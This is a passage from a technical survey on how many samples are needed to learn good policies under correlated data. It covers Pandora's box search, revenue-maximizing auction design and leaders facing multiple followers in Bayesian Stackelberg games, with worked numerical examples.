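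A searcher can recalculate using only the fact that no price so far was low enough to stop, or by conditioning on the exact prices. The first method gives a fixed order with one threshold per box, costs at most 4.43 times as much as the best partially adaptive policy, and takes polynomially many samples to learn. The second has a proven factor of 5.83 and is impossible to learn in general. If prices can be any number in an interval, the price in the first box will almost surely be missing from the samples, which then contain no direct information about the distribution conditional on that price.

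The result for samples also requires the boxes to have similar opening costs. Suppose the first box is nearly free to open and contains a price of 0 except with probability 1/H, while every other box costs H to open. A small sample will probably miss the exception, but the other boxes matter when it occurs, and their opening costs add at least 1 to the average.

*Optimal 4-Approximation for the Correlated Pandora's Problem* (Bansal, Huang and Zhu, 2025) reduces the approximation factor to 4. The method lets fractions of boxes share each time slot, which turns choosing an order into a convex optimization problem. The objective is an average over scenarios, so polynomially many samples are enough to solve the problem approximately, again if the opening costs are not too unequal. A random process then converts the fractions into an order, and the searcher stops when the time spent is comparable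 to the best price found.

All the methods in this table use polynomially many samples, and the factors are relative to the best partially adaptive policy, apart from a small sampling error:

| Method | Factor | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Try all orders, stop as in ski rental | 1.58 | exponential |
| Chawla and colleagues | 9.22 | polynomial |
| Gergatsouli and Tzamos | 4.43 | polynomial |
| Bansal and colleagues | 4 | polynomial |

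Achieving a factor below 4 is NP-hard, even when the distribution is known. The gap between 1.58 and 4 therefore comes from computational hardness, and more samples would not close it.

Computation also limits fully adaptive policies. Chawla, Gergatsouli and colleagues (2021), in *Approximating Pandora's Box with Correlations*, assume that the searcher has a complete list of M scenarios and their probabilities, so there is nothing to learn from samples. They show that finding a nearly optimal policy is then essentially as hard as the *uniform decision tree* problem, which asks for the quickest series of tests to identify one of M equally likely hypotheses. Their polynomial-time method has an approximation factor of about log M. They say it is a long-standing open question whether a constant factor is possible.

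With rewards instead of prices, the payoff is the reward minus the costs, and it can be close to zero even when both are large. Chawla and colleagues prove in the 2020 paper that, unless P = NP, no efficient method can guarantee a constant fraction of the best payoff, even compared with policies that choose all the boxes to open in advance. This is again a limit on computation, and it doesn't rule out using samples to rank a fixed list of policies to within an additive error.

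### Assuming independence or accepting a weaker standard

The searcher can avoid the exponential number of samples in two ways. The first is to assume the boxes are independent, which gives a policy close to the best of all policies from about n/ε² samples, but the guarantee no longer holds if the assumption is false. The second is to allow any dependence and compare only with policies that open the boxes in a fixed order, which also takes polynomially many samples. If the boxes are independent, this comparison is as strong as comparing with all policies, because the best policy uses a fixed order.

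When dependence is strong, the best fixed order can be much worse than a search that uses the dependence. In the first code example, the best fixed order ignores the code boxes and searches the other 1,000, at an average cost of about 500. A method that matched this standard would still have more than 20 times the cost of a searcher who knows the code.

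## Designing an auction from past valuations

In an auction, each bidder knows the most they would pay for the item, called their *valuation*, but the seller does not. The seller has m samples of past valuations, each covering all n bidders, and must choose the rules before the next bidders arrive.

An auction is *truthful* if bidding one's valuation is at least as good as any other bid, whatever the others do. The best-known example is the second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Bidding below one's valuation cannot lower that price, but it can mean losing the item. In a first-price auction the winner pays their own bid, so bidders have a reason to bid below their valuations. The seller's *expected revenue* is the average total payment over the distribution of valuations.

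Cole and Roughgarden (2015), in *The Sample Complexity of Revenue Maximization*, asked how many samples a seller needs to earn close to the revenue of the best auction for the true distribution. Without limits on the valuations, no finite number is enough. Suppose a single bidder values the item at M² with probability 1/M and at 0 otherwise. The best price, M², earns M on average, but if M is much larger than the number of samples m, all the samples are probably 0 and the seller can only guess M. In the examples below, valuations lie between 0 and 1 unless another range is given.

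### One item and independent bidders

Roger Myerson found the best auction for independent bidders in 1981. It converts each bid v into a *virtual value*

φ(v) = v − (1 − F(v))/f(v),

where F(v) is the probability that this bidder's valuation is at most v, and f is the density. If φ increases with v for every bidder, the item goes to the bidder with the highest virtual value, or to nobody if all are negative. The winner pays the lowest bid that would still have won.

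Suppose A's valuation is uniform between 0 and 1, and B's is uniform between 0 and 0.5. Their virtual values are 2v − 1 and 2v − 0.5. If A bids 0.7 and B bids 0.48, B wins and pays 0.45. A second-price auction would have earned 0.48. But whenever A wins against a bid above 0.25, the handicap makes A pay 0.25 more than B's bid, which more than makes up for such losses on average.

Each bidder's virtual value depends only on that bidder's own distribution, so the seller has to estimate only the n marginals, not the joint probabilities. The natural method is to run Myerson's auction on the product empirical distribution. Guo and colleagues prove that about n/ε² samples are enough for this method, because the problem is strongly monotone, like the two search problems.

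*Targeting Makes Sample Efficiency in Auction Design* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) describes the hard case that makes n/ε² samples necessary, up to logarithmic factors. Each bidder has one of two types, whose valuation distributions differ slightly, and only in the top 1/n. A bidder should win only if they are of the first type and their valuation is in that top part. Telling the types apart takes about 1/ε² samples from the top part, but only one sample in n falls there.

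A seller who could request samples from the top part alone would need far fewer. For 20 bidders and ε = 0.1, n/ε² is 2,000. If the seller can request past valuations from any range that contains at least a tenth of a bidder's distribution, the bound of Hu and colleagues drops to 200, ignoring logarithmic factors.

The number of samples needed depends on n only if the bidders also differ from each other and the seller wants nearly all the possible revenue. Cole and Roughgarden note that when virtual values increase with v, the number needed for bidders with identical distributions depends only on ε. A single sample from each bidder's distribution is enough to earn a quarter of the best revenue, even if the distributions differ.

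### Many items with independent values

With several items, the best auction can be complicated even for one buyer. Every truthful auction for one buyer is equivalent to offering a menu from which the buyer picks a favourite option. An option can be a lottery, such as a 50 percent chance of item 1 and a 30 percent chance of item 2 for a price of 0.6. Even with two items, the best menu may contain infinitely many options.

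Such menus can overfit the samples. Dughmi, Han and Nisan (2014), in *Sampling and Representation Complexity of Revenue Maximization*, give an example with a buyer who wants only one item and values each one independently. Suppose there are 1,000 items, each worth 1 with probability 0.05, 2 with probability 0.00005, and otherwise nothing. Charging 1 for every item earns about 1 per buyer. But on a moderate number of samples, a different menu earns the most possible. It charges 2 for every item. For each past buyer who valued no item at 2, it also offers, at a price of 1, a lottery over exactly the items that buyer valued at 1. A new buyer almost never values all the items in one of these lotteries, so the menu earns only about 0.1 from each new buyer.

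The failure comes from optimizing on the joint empirical distribution. Optimizing on the product empirical distribution avoids it, as in the survey example with lists of answers.

Gonczarowski and Weinberg (2018), in *The Sample Complexity of Up-to-ε Multi-Dimensional Revenue Maximization*, proved that polynomially many samples are enough for any number of bidders and items if all the values are independent. Their proof counts the different auctions the seller's method could return, rather than describing the best auctions.

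With one buyer and 20 items, each with ten possible values, a product empirical distribution consists of 200 observed frequencies. Each frequency is a multiple of 1/m, so there are at most (m + 1)^200 possible distributions. The method returns one auction for each, and the proof adds the best auction for the true distribution to the list. For any one auction on the list, the chance of misjudging its revenue by more than ε falls exponentially in mε². The logarithm of the list's length is only about 200·ln(m + 1), however complicated the auctions are, so a union bound over the whole list works once m is large enough.

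With the constants in the proof, about 2.4 million samples put all the revenue estimates within 0.1 of their true values with 95 percent confidence. Without those constants, the nk/ε² bound is 20,000 samples. If the items could depend on each other in any way, the joint empirical distribution would have 10^20 frequencies, and the counting argument would require more than 10^24 samples.

Real valuations are not limited to ten values, so they have to be rounded, and even a tiny change can make a buyer who is nearly indifferent between an expensive option and a cheap one switch to the cheap one. The seller can prevent this by multiplying every price by 1 − √ε, a remedy that Gonczarowski and Weinberg credit to Noam Nisan. If one option costs at least √ε less than another, its discount is smaller by at least ε, which cancels any gain of up to ε from switching to it. Rounding to multiples of ε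 therefore loses revenue of order √ε, so keeping the error to ε requires rounding to multiples of about ε². With k = 1/ε² values per item, the nk/ε² bound becomes the n/ε⁴ bound of Guo and colleagues for one buyer who wants a single item.

For several bidders and several items, the guarantee covers auctions that are only almost truthful, so a bidder may still gain a little by lying. The known way to remove this incentive takes a number of samples exponential in the number of items, and Gonczarowski and Weinberg leave open whether polynomially many would be enough. No fast method is known for computing nearly optimal auctions in this setting, even when the seller knows the distribution.

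### The exponential bound for correlated items

A buyer's values for different items are often related, since someone who likes one film by a director may like the others. Dughmi and colleagues study one buyer who wants a single item out of n. They prove that for any H between 1 and 2^(n/400) and any way of encoding auctions as strings of bits, there is a distribution of valuations of at most H for which every auction encoded in at most 2^(n/400) bits earns at most an O(1/log H) fraction of the best possible revenue.

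The samples encode any auction that a method derives from them, so a seller who wants a larger fraction of the revenue needs exponentially many samples.

#### A random set of favourites for each type

The construction starts with a buyer who likes a random third of the items. These items are all worth the same amount, 2^x, to the buyer, and the rest are worth nothing. The exponent x is a whole number from 1 to log₂ H, and each value of x occurs with probability 2^(−x). (The small remaining probability, 1/H, does not affect the argument.) The set of favourites is independent of x, so no menu earns more than selling one item to a buyer who values it at 2^x. A price of 2^k sells with probability at most 2 × 2^(−k), so the revenue is at most 2.

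The next step draws 2^(n/100) buyers, called types, in this way and makes the true distribution uniform over them. Any auction chosen before the draw still earns at most about 2, because the types are a large random sample. The chance that it earns more than 3 is so small that, by the union bound, even one auction with a short encoding is unlikely to earn that much.

A seller who knows the types can earn much more. The seller offers one lottery for each type, which gives every item in that type's set the same chance and costs half of what that type would pay for it. Any two of the random sets almost certainly share fewer than half of their items, so a buyer values every other lottery at less than half the value of their own. Buying their own lottery gives them a gain of exactly half its value, so all buyers choose their own, and the seller earns half of the average value, or (log₂ H)/2.

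#### Two thousand items

With 2,000 items there are 2^20 = 1,048,576 types. The theorem covers only encodings of up to 32 bits, so a direct calculation is more informative. If H is 2^20, a seller who knows the types earns about 10. After m samples, the seller has seen at most m types and can earn at most their average value, about 20, from them. The other types are still random draws to the seller and yield at most 2 on average. With 10,000 samples, the expected revenue is at most about 2.2. An expected revenue of 5 requires at least 190,000 samples, and this number doubles with every 100 additional items.

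Observing one type provides no information about the others, as with the code boxes in the search problem, so the bound applies to the decision itself.

A seller who accepts a fraction of order 1/log H needs far less data. Dughmi and colleagues consider charging the same price for every item, chosen from 1, 2, 4 and so on up to H. The best of these prices earns at least 1/(2·log₂ H) of the average value of the buyer's favourite item. The number of samples needed to find it depends on H but not on the number of items.

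Some correlated valuations are also easier. If the options are quantities of one good, and a larger quantity is never worth less than a smaller one, a menu of polynomial size can earn close to the best revenue for fixed H and ε. Polynomially many samples are enough to find such a menu.

### Correlation within small groups

Gonczarowski and Weinberg extend their counting argument to partial correlation. If items are correlated only in pairs, the seller can treat each pair as one variable. In the example with 20 items and ten values each, this gives ten variables with 100 values each, or 1,000 frequencies instead of 200. The number of samples needed remains polynomial in the number of items.

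If a bidder's values are correlated across items but bidders are independent of one another, the bound is polynomial in the number of bidders and exponential in the number of items. Hu and colleagues mention later work by Johannes Brustle and others that gives polynomial bounds for certain families of structured dependence.

### One item and correlated bidders

With one item and n correlated bidders, there are again k^n joint outcomes. But several earlier analyses bounded the complexity of a class of auctions, and Guo and colleagues point out that these bounds imply that about n/ε³ samples are enough for the seller to compete with the best auction in the class, even when valuations are correlated.

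The n/ε³ figure comes from counting the auctions of Myerson's form when valuations are rounded to multiples of ε. Each auction is determined by a ranking of all bidder-valuation pairs and a cut-off below which nobody wins. With 20 bidders and ten positive valuations each, there are 200 pairs and at most 201! auctions, and the logarithm of 201! is about 870. By Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound, about 44,000 samples put the average revenue of every such auction within 0.1 of its expected revenue, with 95 percent confidence. In general, the logarithm of the number of auctions is of order n/ε, up to a logarithmic factor, and dividing by ε² gives n/ε³.

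This works under any dependence among the valuations, because the class of auctions is simple even when the distribution is complex. But the best auction in the class may earn much less than one that exploits the dependence.

### Extracting the full surplus

Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean showed in 1985 that correlation between bidders' valuations can let a seller take the entire surplus. The item always goes to the bidder who values it most, and the seller's expected revenue equals the average of the highest valuation. *Optimal Auctions for Correlated Buyers with Sampling* (Fu, Haghpanah and colleagues, 2018) describes the method, which adds side payments to a second-price auction.

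Suppose that two bidders each value the item at 1 or 2 with equal probability, and that their valuations agree with probability 0.8. In a second-price auction, a bidder with valuation 1 gains nothing. A bidder with valuation 2 gains 1 if the other's valuation is 1, or 0.2 on average. The seller adds a side payment that depends only on the other bidder's bid. Each bidder receives 0.067 if the other bids 1 and pays 0.267 if the other bids 2. A bidder with valuation 1 therefore pays an average of 0.8 × (−0.067) + 0.2 × 0.267 = 0 in side payments. A bidder with valuation 2 pays an average of 0.2, which equals the gain from the auction. Average revenue rises from 1.4 to 1.6, the average of the higher of the two valuations.

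The auction remains truthful because bidders can't influence their own side payments. The method works if, for each bidder, the others' valuations have linearly independent conditional distributions, one for each valuation the bidder could have. If the bidders' valuations are independent of each other, these conditional distributions are all the same, so a bidder's side payment would be the same on average whatever their valuation.

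Bidders break even only on average, and a bidder with valuation 1 sometimes pays 0.267 and gets nothing. The payments become much larger when the correlation is weak. If the valuations agree with probability 0.51, each bidder has to receive 12.0 or pay 12.5, for an item worth at most 2. The auction is also sensitive to estimation errors. If it is designed for a probability of 0.51 but the true probability is 0.5, a bidder with valuation 1 loses about 0.25 on average and would do better not to take part.

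#### Side payments that depend on samples

Fu and colleagues study a seller who knows only that the true distribution belongs to a finite family, every member of which satisfies Crémer and McLean's condition. The seller may need very many samples to identify the distribution. For any small γ, they give two candidate distributions that take on the order of 1/γ² samples to distinguish, because the two differ only by a slight tendency for one bidder to have the higher valuation. If bidders must at least break even on average, no auction that ignores the samples can earn a constant fraction of the surplus under both distributions.

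One solution is to let the side payments depend directly on the samples. If the family has M distributions that span a linear space of dimension d, then M − d + 1 samples are enough to extract the full surplus under every one of them, and for some families this method needs that many. If the distributions are linearly independent, one sample is enough.

For example, let the probability of agreement in the two-bidder case be either 0.8 or 0.7. The seller draws one past pair of valuations and charges each bidder as follows, where a minus sign means that the bidder receives money:

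| Other bidder's bid | Past pair agrees | Past pair differs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | −1.33 |
| 2 | −0.25 | 2.33 |

If the probability is 0.8, the first row averages −0.067 and the second 0.267, as before. If it is 0.7, the rows average −0.225 and 0.525, the right side payments for that case. The seller does not have to decide which probability is correct, although one past pair is hardly any evidence about it.

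The same example explains the formula for the number of samples. With s samples, the average side payment is a polynomial of degree at most s in the probability of agreement. If there are M candidate probabilities, this polynomial must take the right value at M points. A polynomial of degree M − 1 can always do this, so M − 1 samples are enough. The formula M − d + 1 gives the same number, because the distributions span a space of dimension d = 2.

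The right average is not guaranteed outside the family. If the true probability is 0.75, a bidder with valuation 2 loses about 0.01 on average. The theorem does not cover unrestricted distributions, because they form an infinite family. Fu and colleagues conclude that the seller's precise knowledge may not be the main reason full extraction seems unrealistic. The method also assumes that bidders know the distribution exactly, care only about their average gain and accept possible losses.

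### Coordinating bidders in first-price auctions

Many online advertising markets now use first-price auctions, in which each bidder must guess how the others will bid. Platforms that bid on behalf of advertisers could coordinate those bids. In *Learning to Coordinate Bidders in Non-Truthful Auctions* (Fu and Lin, 2025), a mediator recommends a strategy to each bidder, specifying a bid for every possible valuation. The recommendations form a *Bayes correlated equilibrium* if no bidder can gain on average by departing from them. When the valuations of the n bidders are independent, about n/ε² samples are enough to find an approximate equilibrium, in which no bidder can gain more than order ε by departing. This also holds for all-pay auctions, where losers pay their bids too.

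The mediator has to estimate every bidder's expected gain under all the strategies it might recommend. This is impossible if strategies can be arbitrary. Suppose one bidder has valuation 1 and bids 0.5, and the other's valuation is uniform between 0 and 1. The second bidder's strategy could be to bid 0 at every sampled valuation and 1 at all others. The first bidder would then win on every sample but almost never on new valuations.

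Fu and Lin show that in equilibrium a higher valuation never leads to a lower bid, except when the bidder has no chance of winning. So a rival outbids a given bid exactly when the rival's valuation is above some cut-off. This limits the possible patterns of wins and losses enough that the pseudo-dimension is of order n·log n.

The joint empirical distribution estimates these gains well but works poorly for computing an equilibrium. If all the sampled valuations are different, a bidder can tell from their own valuation which sample was drawn, and so knows everyone else's valuation. The mediator therefore uses the product empirical distribution. To show that it also estimates the gains accurately, Fu and Lin shuffle each bidder's column of sampled valuations separately. Under independence, the shuffled table is as good a sample as the original, and the average over all shuffles equals the estimate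 from the product empirical distribution.

### A fixed distribution and a growing sample

With one item and one buyer, the expected loss of revenue falls exponentially not only for two-valued distributions but, as Hanneke and colleagues prove, for every fixed distribution with finite support. If the seller posts the price that did best on the samples, the probability that this price is suboptimal is at most

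exp(−qm) + 2·exp(−mg²/(8p²)),

where q is the probability that the valuation equals the best price, g is the difference in revenue between the best price and the next best, and p is the highest possible valuation. With q = 0.1, g = 0.05 and p = 1, the bound is 0.4 percent for 20,000 samples and below one in 100,000 for 40,000. The seller does not know q and g, so the formula cannot tell them when to stop collecting data.

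This simple method needs finite support. Suppose the valuation is always a power of 4 (1, 4, 16 and so on) and is at least 4^j with probability 1/(2·4^j) for every j ≥ 1. A price of 1 earns 1, while every higher price 4^j earns only 0.5 on average. But when j is large, 4^j samples have a 9 percent chance of including at least two that reach 4^j, which makes that price appear to earn 2 or more. This can happen for every large j, so the expected loss does not converge to zero as the number of samples grows. Hanneke and colleagues obtain a nearly exponential rate in such cases by requiring a higher price to beat all lower ones by a margin that shrinks slowly as data accumulate.

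They leave auctions with several bidders for future work. When the items' values are correlated, a fast rate for each fixed distribution could require very many samples before it applies. For example, the distribution over 1,048,576 types also has finite support, but the seller's revenue stays close to 2 until the samples include a sizeable share of the types.

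## A leader facing many followers of unknown types

A seller who announces the rules of an auction moves first, and the bidders respond. Economists call a game with this order of moves a *Stackelberg game*, after Heinrich von Stackelberg, who used it in 1934 to analyse competition between firms. *Learning to Play Multi-Follower Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (Personnat, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studies a leader who plays such a game against n followers for T rounds.

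In each round, the leader commits to a *mixed strategy*, which assigns a probability to each of its L actions. Each of the n followers has one of k private types and, after seeing the mixed strategy, picks whichever of A actions is best for that type. A follower's payoff depends on its own action and the leader's, but not on the other followers' actions. The leader knows every type's payoffs but not the joint distribution from which the followers' types are drawn each round.

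For example, suppose that a bus company decides each day whether to send an inspector, and two passengers decide whether to buy tickets. Riding without a ticket is worth 1 to a passenger if no inspector comes and 0 otherwise. Buying a ticket is worth 0.8 to a cautious passenger and 0.5 to a bold one. If the company announces an inspection probability of x, riding without a ticket is worth 1 − x on average, so cautious passengers pay once x reaches 0.2 and bold ones once it reaches 0.5. (Followers break ties in the leader's favour.) The company saves 0.4 on days without an inspector and receives a subsidy of 0.6 on days when both passengers pay. If p is the probability that both are cautious, its expected utility is:

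| Inspection probability | Who pays | Expected utility | Highest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.2 | nobody | 0.4(1 − x) | 0.4 |
| 0.2 to just below 0.5 | cautious passengers | 0.4(1 − x) + 0.6p | 0.32 + 0.6p |
| 0.5 or more | everybody | 0.4(1 − x) + 0.6 | 0.8 |

Inspecting on 20 percent of days is better than inspecting on half of them if p is above 0.8. If each passenger is cautious with probability 0.9, p can be anywhere from 0.8 to 0.9, depending on how their types are correlated.

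The leader's *regret* is the total expected utility it loses over the T rounds by not always playing the best fixed strategy. If p is 0.9, the best strategy earns 0.86 a day. A company that inspects on half the days earns 0.06 less a day, so its regret after 1,000 days is 60.

### From the estimation error to the regret

Suppose first that the leader sees the followers' types after each round. The natural method is to play the strategy that would have earned the most against the types observed so far. There are k^n combinations of types, so after t rounds their joint empirical distribution can have a total variation error of order √(k^n/t). The leader loses at most twice this error in the next round. Since the sum of 1/√t over T rounds is at most 2√T, the total regret is at most of order √(k^n·T).

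Personnat and colleagues prove this bound. By Lin's theorem on the joint empirical distribution, the estimation error is of this order even for some independent types, but that does not by itself imply that the regret can be this large.

The conclusion does not follow, because total variation distance measures the largest error over all functions of the types, and the leader's strategies correspond to only some of these functions. If the bus has 20 passengers and the subsidy requires all of them to pay, the company still needs to estimate only one number, the probability p that all 20 are cautious. By Hoeffding's inequality, 10,000 days of data are enough to estimate p to within 0.014 with 95 percent confidence, even though they include less than 1 percent of the 1,048,576 possible combinations of types.

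### Regions in which the responses are fixed

In more complicated games the leader needs more than one number, but still far fewer than k^n. A *response table* lists the action each follower would choose for each type. It has nk entries, so there are A^(nk) possible tables. Two passengers with two types and two actions have 16 possible tables, but only three occur, one for each row of the table above. Personnat and colleagues use the term *best-response region* for a set of strategies that lead to the same response table.

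Suppose a leader with three actions faces 20 followers, each with two types and two actions. The leader's mixed strategies form a triangle, with one corner for each action. Each type of each follower is indifferent between its two actions along a straight line and prefers a different action on each side. There are 40 such lines, which divide the triangle into at most 821 pieces. There are 2^40, or about 10^12, possible response tables, but nearly all of them describe responses that no single strategy can produce.

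In general, the number of regions is O(n^L·k^L·A^(2L)), which grows polynomially with the number of followers when the number of leader actions is fixed. In the example, the formula gives about 4.1 million, which is far from the actual number.

Within a region, the responses do not change, so the leader's expected utility is linear in the mixed strategy:

U(x) = Σ x(ℓ)·(average utility of action ℓ under the region's response table),

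where the sum runs over the leader's L actions. The L averages therefore determine the utility of every strategy in the region. For 821 regions and three actions, that makes 2,463 averages, and every past set of types provides one observation of each. Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound put all of them within 0.024 of their true values after 10,000 rounds, with 95 percent confidence. The utilities of all the infinitely many strategies are then equally accurate, however the types are correlated.

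Personnat and colleagues prove a general bound by a similar route. Linear functions of L numbers have pseudo-dimension L, which controls the error inside one region, and a union bound extends this to all regions. The resulting regret is of order

√(L·T·log(nkAT)).

The number of followers appears only inside the logarithm.

#### Independent types

If the types are independent, the leader can use the product empirical distribution instead. Its total variation error is of order √(nk/t), so the regret is at most of order √(nk·T), and this holds for any number of leader actions. For the example with n = 20, k = A = 2, L = 3 and T = 10,000, the bounds are as follows, with constants omitted:

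| What the leader observes | Bound on the regret | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Types, possibly correlated (from total variation) | √(k^n·T) | 102,400 |
| Types, possibly correlated (from regions) | √(L·T·log(nkAT)) | 639 |
| Independent types | √(nk·T) | 632 |
| Lower bound for every method | √(min{L, nk}·T) | 173 |

The regret cannot exceed T, because utilities lie between 0 and 1. The first bound is therefore uninformative here, and remains so until T exceeds k^n, which is about a million rounds. The next two bounds are small enough to be useful, and assuming independence lowers the bound only slightly compared with allowing any correlation.

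Constants matter at this scale. With all of them included, summing the expected errors of the 2,463 averages over all rounds bounds the regret at about 830, or 0.083 per round.

Independence can still help in practice. Personnat and colleagues simulated a game with two followers, six types each and two leader actions. When the types were independent, the product estimate led to less regret than the joint estimate, on average over 2,000 runs. However, their bound on computing time with the product estimate is exponential in n.

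### Hidden signs in a leader's game

The lower bound turns the problem of learning a distribution into a game. Personnat and colleagues start with one follower, whose types come in c pairs. The types have the same probabilities as the paired outcomes in the lower bound for arbitrary distributions, with a hidden sign for each pair and a bias of γ. The leader has 2c actions, one for each type. The follower can respond well, which gives the leader a payoff of 1, or badly, which gives 0.

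Given its payoffs, a follower type responds well if the leader plays the action named after it more often than the action named after the other type in its pair. The leader can therefore get a good response from only one type in each pair, and should favour the more common one. A mixed strategy is thus a guess at all c signs. Each wrong sign lowers the leader's payoff by γ/c per round and adds the same amount to the total variation distance between the guessed distribution and the true one.

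The leader's loss in a round thus equals the error of an estimated distribution over 2c outcomes. Reducing that error well below γ takes on the order of c/γ² samples. If γ is of order √(c/T), the T rounds provide too few samples, and the leader loses about γ per round, or √(c·T) in total.

Personnat and colleagues extend this to n followers by dividing nk types among them, k for each. Every follower also has a neutral type, which occurs with probability 1 − 1/(100n). The leader earns 1 only if exactly one follower has a non-neutral type and that follower responds well. About one round in 100 is then equivalent to a round of the single-follower game with nk types. The lower bound therefore holds even when the followers' types are independent.

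The factor of 100 does not affect the order of the bound, but it means that 173 is not a real minimum for the example. Calculating directly with one pair of types gives a more reliable figure. If their probabilities are 0.506 and 0.494 and the leader doesn't know which is which, every method has an expected regret of at least about 26 over 10,000 rounds in one of the two cases. The best possible regret for the hardest game of this size is therefore between about 26 and 830.

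### More leader actions than follower types

Personnat and colleagues describe their bounds for observed types as "tight in all parameters" in their discussion, but in their abstract they claim only that the lower bound almost matches the upper bound. For independent types, the two bounds agree up to logarithmic factors. For correlated types, their summary table gives an upper bound of √(min{L, k^n}·T) and a lower bound of √(min{L, nk}·T), which agree only if L is at most about nk. With n = 20 followers, k = 2 types and L = 1,000 leader actions, the upper bound is five times the lower bound. With a million actions, it is about 160 times the lower bound.

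Counting response tables closes most of this gap. Every strategy leads to one of the A^(nk) tables, so the utilities of all strategies depend on at most L·A^(nk) averages, whether or not the types are correlated. Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound then give a regret of order

√((nk·log A + log L + log T)·T).

The leader uses the same method as before, and only the analysis changes. With 1,000 actions and T = 10,000, the regret is at most about 1,700, including constants. The bound from regions is about 11,700 even without constants, which is more than T.

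The term log L is small for any realistic number of actions, but it can't be removed. Suppose the followers' actions reveal their types, and the leader has one action for each of the 2^524,288 patterns of hidden signs over the joint types. Each pattern marks one joint type in every pair as the likelier, and the corresponding action earns 1 if the joint type that occurs is marked. Log L is then of order k^n, and the leader has to learn an arbitrary distribution, with regret of order √(k^n·T) over a long enough run. If the types were independent, the regret would still be at most of order √(nk·T). Assuming independence therefore saves more than a logarithmic factor only if L is exponentially large in nk.

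#### One follower with k^n types

The counting argument rules out a lower bound of √(min{L, k^n}·T) for moderate L. That bound would follow if the lower-bound game for a single follower, which works with any number of types, could be played with k^n types split among n followers.

The conversion fails because no follower knows the joint type. A single follower with 1,048,576 types can respond to each type separately, so 1,048,576 leader actions are enough to express each of the 2^524,288 sign patterns as a mixed strategy. If 20 followers each know only their own type, a follower whose type is 1 has to respond the same way whatever the other 19 followers' types are. Their responses therefore fill a table with 40 entries, and over all the leader's strategies they can produce at most 2^40 patterns of behaviour.

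Personnat and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the assumption that followers do not affect each other's payoffs. If payoffs do depend on other followers' actions, the followers play a game among themselves once the leader has committed, and a follower's type alone no longer determines its response. The bounds √(k^n·T) and √(nk·T) still hold, provided the leader can work out which equilibrium the followers will reach, because these bounds rely only on total variation distance. The proofs that use regions no longer apply.

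### A leader who sees only actions

A leader who sees the followers' types can work out how they would have responded to every possible strategy. If the leader sees only their actions, it learns about just one region each round. For example, a bus company that inspects on half the days sees everybody pay and learns nothing about how many passengers are cautious. To find out, it has to inspect on 20 percent of days, which may cost it money.

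This is a *bandit problem*, named after slot machines, in which a gambler learns about a machine only by playing it. Personnat and colleagues treat each best-response region as a machine. In each round, their method takes the highest estimated utility in each region, adds a margin for uncertainty that shrinks as the leader plays the region more often, and chooses the region with the largest total. Observations from one strategy can be used for all the others in the same region, since the followers' actions have the same distribution throughout. The regret is of order

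√(n^L·k^L·A^(2L)·L·T·log T),

or about 1.06 million in the example, so this bound is empty too. Using the maximum of 821 regions instead of the general formula reduces it to about 15,000, which is still more than T. The margin for a region stays above 1 until the leader has played it 165 times, while 10,000 rounds allow an average of only 12 plays per region. With so few rounds, the method spends most of its time exploring.

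Personnat and colleagues also give a method with regret of order k^n·√T·log T. The expected utility is a linear function of the probabilities of the k^n joint types, so the method treats those probabilities as unknown coefficients. The regret bound does not depend on the number of leader actions, so it is better when there are few followers and many leader actions. In a simulation with two followers and two leader actions, where the theory does not favour either method, the region-based method had lower regret.

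The only known lower bound for this setting is √(min{L, nk}·T), the same bound as for observed types. It is an open question whether a method can achieve regret of √T times a polynomial in n, k and L.

### Clues about the next follower

A leader may also have evidence about which type of follower it will face. Wildlife parks, for example, use motion sensors and camera footage to predict what kind of intruder has entered. For a single follower whose possible payoffs are known, *Nearly-Optimal Bandit Learning in Stackelberg Games with Side Information* (Balcan, Bernasconi and colleagues, 2025) achieves regret of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, when the leader learns only about the strategy it played. The best earlier bound was of order T^(2/3).

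The leader can use such evidence to predict the follower's type and play the best strategy against it, but Balcan, Fragkia and Harris (2025), in *Learning in Structured Stackelberg Games*, show that learning to predict the type can be much harder than learning to play well. They assume that an unknown rule from a given set determines the type from the evidence. The *Littlestone dimension* of the set is the number of mistakes that the best predictor makes in the worst case. They construct a game in which this number is infinite, yet the leader can learn to play optimally. The Littlestone dimension counts every wrong prediction equally, although confusing two types does no harm if the same strategy is best against both. They define a measure that takes the leader's utilities into account and determines the best possible regret.

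### Followers with unknown payoffs

So far the leader has known what each type wants and only had to learn how common the types are. Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types*, drop this assumption for a single follower. They point out that the assumption would require a defender in a security application to know which targets every possible attacker prefers.

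If the leader sees only actions, the regret can be enormous even in a small game. One example has three leader actions, four follower actions and three equally likely types. The triangle of the leader's mixed strategies is divided into a very large number of small triangles. In one of these, all three types choose the only action that benefits the leader. Everywhere else, the leader earns nothing and sees one of the other three actions with equal probability. A failed attempt therefore rules out at most six triangles, those that meet at the chosen point, and gives no other information about where to look next.

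The number of triangles depends on how precisely the follower's payoffs are specified. Bollini and colleagues state a lower bound of order 2^(2b) for payoffs with b bits, which would be about 10^19 for 32-bit numbers. Their proof supports a somewhat weaker bound, still exponential in b, because payoffs that single out one triangle take a constant factor more bits than the grid itself, which reduces the exponent. The search does eventually end, so the result does not rule out learning over an unlimited number of rounds, but the search can take far too many rounds to be useful.

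If the leader also sees the types, learning becomes feasible again. Bollini and colleagues divide the rounds into stages, halving the error tolerance each time. In each stage, the leader first estimates how common the types are and sets aside those too rare to matter. For each remaining type, the leader maps the regions by repeating a strategy until that type appears and noting its response. The leader then discards every strategy that is clearly worse than the best. For a fixed number of leader actions, the regret is of order k²·√T, up to logarithmic factors and a term that grows much more slowly with T.

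The result covers one follower. Treating 20 followers with two types each as a single follower with 1,048,576 types would make k² about 10^12. The dependence on the number of leader actions is exponential, and Bollini and colleagues cite earlier work showing that this is unavoidable when the payoffs are unknown, even if the follower has only one type.

### The cost of computing a strategy

When the payoffs are known and the types are observed, the number of leader actions has little effect on the regret but a large effect on the computation. Personnat and colleagues find the best strategy for the observed types by solving one linear program for each region. To list the regions, they start from any one and repeatedly change a single entry of its response table, checking each time whether some strategy produces the new table. For a fixed number of leader actions, the running time is polynomial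 in n, k, A and T.

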